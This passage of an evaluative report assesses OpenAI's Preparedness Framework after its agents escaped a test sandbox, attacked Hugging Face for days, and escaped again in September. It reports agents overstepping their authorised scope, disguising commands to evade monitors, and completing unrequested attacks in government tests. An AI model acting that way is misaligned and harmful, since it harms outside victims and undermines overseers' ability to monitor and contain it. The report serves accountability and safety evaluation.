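On the other side, the framework places evaluation before the decision to deploy. OpenAI could also argue that it cannot finish its safeguards until tests have shown what a model can do. This argument is weaker for containment, because engineers can attack a sandbox themselves before putting a new model inside it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's defence was that the safeguard applied only to models with long-range autonomy. That defence would be hard to use here, because the agents attacked another company for days without human direction.

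The third row depends on dates that OpenAI controls. On 7 August, the company could not rule out Critical ability. On 18 August, it said that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and that some Astra training already met them. On 1 September, it made the formal Critical designation and declared the safeguards ready. On that timetable, OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without suitable safeguards, so the duty to halt never took effect.

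A company could always avoid the halt this way, by waiting to designate a model until its safeguards were finished. To find out whether that happened, a reviewer would need the date OpenAI approved its Critical standard, the training logs for August and the evaluation results as they arrived. OpenAI has publicly described its new measures, but not how well they must work to count as Critical-level protection.

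Both pauses followed incidents. OpenAI says that immediately after the July incident it paused research runs that could execute code or use internet-connected tools, about two weeks before it reached any conclusion about Astra. The September pause followed the second escape. The reported problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and the framework has no threshold for how reliably a model must do so. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

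The strongest contrary reading is that the attack made OpenAI act urgently, but the framework determined what it did about Astra. After the attack, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it found that Astra might be Critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. This supports the contrary reading, because a working framework should treat a model more strictly based on its level. Either the attack or the framework could have caused the hold on the largest training run, and determining which would require internal records.

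### Were the systems safer because of it?

The framework probably helped make OpenAI's released products safer, but before July it did little to contain models that were being tested. Confidence in the first finding is low to moderate because nobody knows what OpenAI would have built without the framework. Confidence in the second is high.

OpenAI's experiments after the attack suggest that its product safeguards work. With the instructions and software that surround its coding product, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure was less than 1 per cent of its level in the simpler test set-up. The framework requires safeguards against misuse before a High model's release, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since it first treated a model as High in February. But the experiments were preliminary, OpenAI ran them itself, and it also had commercial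 reasons to stop its products from hacking people.

None of those safeguards protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had switched them off for the test. A company with no framework might still have run ExploitGym, since developers want to know how good their models are at hacking. Even so, the framework encouraged tests of unrestrained models but had no rule for when staff should stop one, which the person who took the call on 27 June needed more than a definition of Critical.

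Containment has improved in one respect, the speed of detection. In July, agents had been back on the internet for about 11 days before OpenAI detected the activity that led it to them. In September, monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also replayed the July records through its new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the breach. The September result is stronger evidence, because in the replay OpenAI already knew what it was looking for.

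The framework is unlikely to be the main cause of that improvement. It had been in force for 15 months when the attack happened, and during that time OpenAI did not monitor all of its research runs. OpenAI expanded its monitoring coverage in the weeks after the attack.

Monitoring also needs accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. These statements could both be true if the monitors use different records from those transcripts, but an evaluator should ask which records they use. In its September guidelines, OpenAI recommends storing transcripts where agents cannot alter them.

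Two tests of Astra seem to contradict each other:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: share of tests in which the model tried to attack surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |
| UK AI Security Institute: share of simulated runs in which the model completed an attack nobody had requested | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was its most aligned model to date. The institute's results, which The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), are evidence against that conclusion. OpenAI based its test on the Hugging Face incident, so Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misbehaviour without becoming safer in unfamiliar situations.

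The two tests also differ in that OpenAI counted attempted attacks, while the institute counted completed ones. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30 per cent of the institute's runs. If Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent, they would complete attacks in about 6.3 and 29.1 per cent of runs. Astra would then have no greater tendency to attack than Sol, but it would still put potential victims in more danger because far more of its attempts would succeed. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, as they were in ExploitGym, so its figures are most relevant to the next internal test.

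The best argument against this verdict is that the framework limited the damage to a single research environment. If OpenAI had sold these models with as little protection as they had in the test, attacks could have come from thousands of customers' accounts. This is a reasonable defence of the rules on release, but not of the rules on development, a stage the framework was already supposed to cover.

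### Did outsiders lose confidence, and were they right?

Outsiders probably lost trust in OpenAI's ability to contain its models, and they were right to. They also had some reason to think better of its willingness to disclose problems. Our confidence is moderate on the first change and low on the second, because nobody surveyed the same people about OpenAI before and after the attack.

The signs of lost confidence come from specialists. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to explain what had happened. In *Planned Obsolescence*, one of the outside investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported on 1 September that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. The escape on 20 September,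 after OpenAI had rebuilt much of its research security, confirmed this.

The attack should have changed people's view of containment more than their view of the products. It showed that the framework's security controls had not kept High models inside a sandbox, even though a reader of the framework could have assumed they would. OpenAI's full safeguards were off during the test, so it revealed little about customers' agents that run behind them.

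OpenAI deserves some credit for giving Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and inviting them back twice when they found gaps in the data. The investigators took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators said they had disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions.

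However, the investigation did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the test continue in June. The investigators also disclosed that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

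OpenAI's July disclosure is weaker evidence of good character than its disclosure of the September escape. OpenAI's role in the breach would probably have come out anyway, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. An outsider would have had much more trouble discovering the September escape, which was a brief connection from inside a training run.

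A dispute over staffing also affected confidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. Outsiders should not change their estimate much because of a contested report. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing who led this work and how many people did it, before and after July.

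Someone could argue that the events should have raised confidence overall, because OpenAI delayed its most important training run and accepted monitoring that it estimates adds about 20 per cent to the computing being monitored. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

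These sacrifices would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had made them before the attack. A careless company whose agents had just hacked a well-known business would probably pause too, if only to limit the scandal. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI reportedly did so in response to its own tests rather than harm to an outsider. But it did so in the same month as its second escape, when releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been especially hard to defend.

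### What one grade would hide

Suppose an evaluator had to combine all this into a score out of 100 by averaging the results of the three tests. For illustration, OpenAI might get 80 for the safety of its released products and 20 for the containment of models under test, which average to 50 on the first test. It might also get 50 for how well outsiders' confidence matches the evidence. If OpenAI kept all four testable promises, its adherence score would be 100 and its overall score 67. If it kept only one, those scores would be 25 and 42. A few training logs and approval dates that outsiders have not seen could make the difference between the two overall scores.

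The average would also mislead almost everyone who used it. A hospital group choosing a model should look mainly at the 80, and ask for the terms under which OpenAI can change the safeguards. The 20 is the relevant figure for Hugging Face's security team, because Hugging Face was not relying on a product's safeguards when the agents attacked it. For a regulator, the three promises marked "not shown" are the most useful, because each one identifies a document to request.
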